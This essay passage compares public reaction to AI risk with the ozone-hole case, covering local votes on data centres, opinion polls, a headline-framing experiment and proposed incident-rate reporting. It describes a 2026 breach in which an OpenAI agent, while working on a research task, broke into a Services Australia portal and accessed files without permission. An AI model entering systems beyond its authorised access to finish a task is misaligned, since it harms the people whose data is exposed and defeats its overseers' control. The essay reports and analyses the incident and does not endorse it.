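American voters have reacted most clearly to AI in local ballots on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents of data centres mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Like the spray can, these are concrete, local and easy to blame on someone. But solving the local problem may do nothing to reduce the risk from AI itself. If a town protects its water by refusing a data centre, and the company builds it in the next state instead, the model will be just as powerful.

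Concern about data centres could still contribute indirectly. Public concern about spray cans in the 1970s helped produce the law that later let the EPA regulate other CFCs. Campaigners who oppose data centres are building organisations and relationships with politicians that they could use for other AI issues. Conversely, the Straits Times reports that the Medicare breach increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals in Australia, although the agent's behaviour had nothing to do with where the computers were.

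Job loss is a more personal concern than extinction, and a far more common one. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear a catastrophe may both support slowing AI down, but a policy of retraining and compensating workers could satisfy the first group without reassuring the second.

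### Polls and experiments

General unease about AI was widespread before the incidents of 2026. Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The question does not distinguish people who dislike chatbots from people who expect a catastrophe, so it is a poor measure of how well people understand the larger danger.

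The results of polls about specific policies depend heavily on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. Most people would probably give a similar answer about a new drug or aircraft. A harder question would be whether they would accept a slower search for medical treatments, or a Chinese lead in AI, in exchange for delaying superhuman AI.

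Experiments can show which messages change opinion, because researchers randomly assign who sees each one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three such experiments, with a total of 10,800 participants, in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

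The result is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present dangers, at least among people reading headlines. Such talk could still distract politicians or take up space in newspapers. The result also doesn't show whether hearing about a lost job or a hacked website makes people more worried about catastrophe.

To compare the signals, researchers could show one group an account of the Medicare breach, a second group a statement by experts, a third group a story about someone harmed by AI, and a fourth group nothing about AI. If half of the fourth group supports stricter regulation, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. They should question everyone again a month later, since concern that fades within a week is unlikely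 to affect a vote. They should also ask what people think caused the problem and what would fix it, because, as with ozone, asking only about worry would miss any misunderstandings.

### The Medicare breach and the ozone map

Of these signals, the Medicare breach is the most like the ozone hole, because something researchers had warned about happened outside a test and a government responded.

| | Ozone map, 1985 | Medicare breach, 2026 |
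|---|---|---|
| What people could see | An area of low ozone the size of a continent | A timeline and some emails |
| Who discovered it | British and American government scientists | The company whose agent caused it |
| Outside confirmation | Ground stations in Antarctica | Services Australia's security staff |
| Harm at the time | A severe loss of ozone, far from most people | Unauthorised access to files, with no known victims |
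| Cause | Disputed until late 1987 | Known when the public heard |
| How often it recurs | Every spring | Irregularly |
| Government response | A treaty, 22 months after the map reached the press | National recommendations, 47 days after disclosure |

The breach showed its cause more clearly than the ozone map did. Nobody seriously disputed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal, whereas scientists argued for two years about what caused the ozone hole. The government also responded faster, though accepting recommendations is much easier than negotiating a treaty.

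The map showed the scale of the problem much better than the breach did. Viewers could see that the ozone loss covered all of Antarctica, but one hacked website doesn't show how often agents do such things. The map also showed part of the predicted harm, whereas the breach was only a precursor to the harm predicted from AI, caused by an agent trying to finish a research task.

AI companies could make their incident reports more informative by giving a rate. Each quarter, an outside body could publish how many times agents entered systems without permission per 100 million runs, using the same definition for every company. This would give reporters a regular reason to cover the subject, as the annual ozone maps did, and let readers see whether the problem was growing. The body would need enough cases to establish a trend. If the number of runs stayed about the same, a rise from 4 intrusions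 to 8 could easily be chance, while a rise from 40 to 80 almost certainly would not be. Even with a clear rise, the body would have to check whether agents were intruding more often or companies were detecting more of the intrusions.
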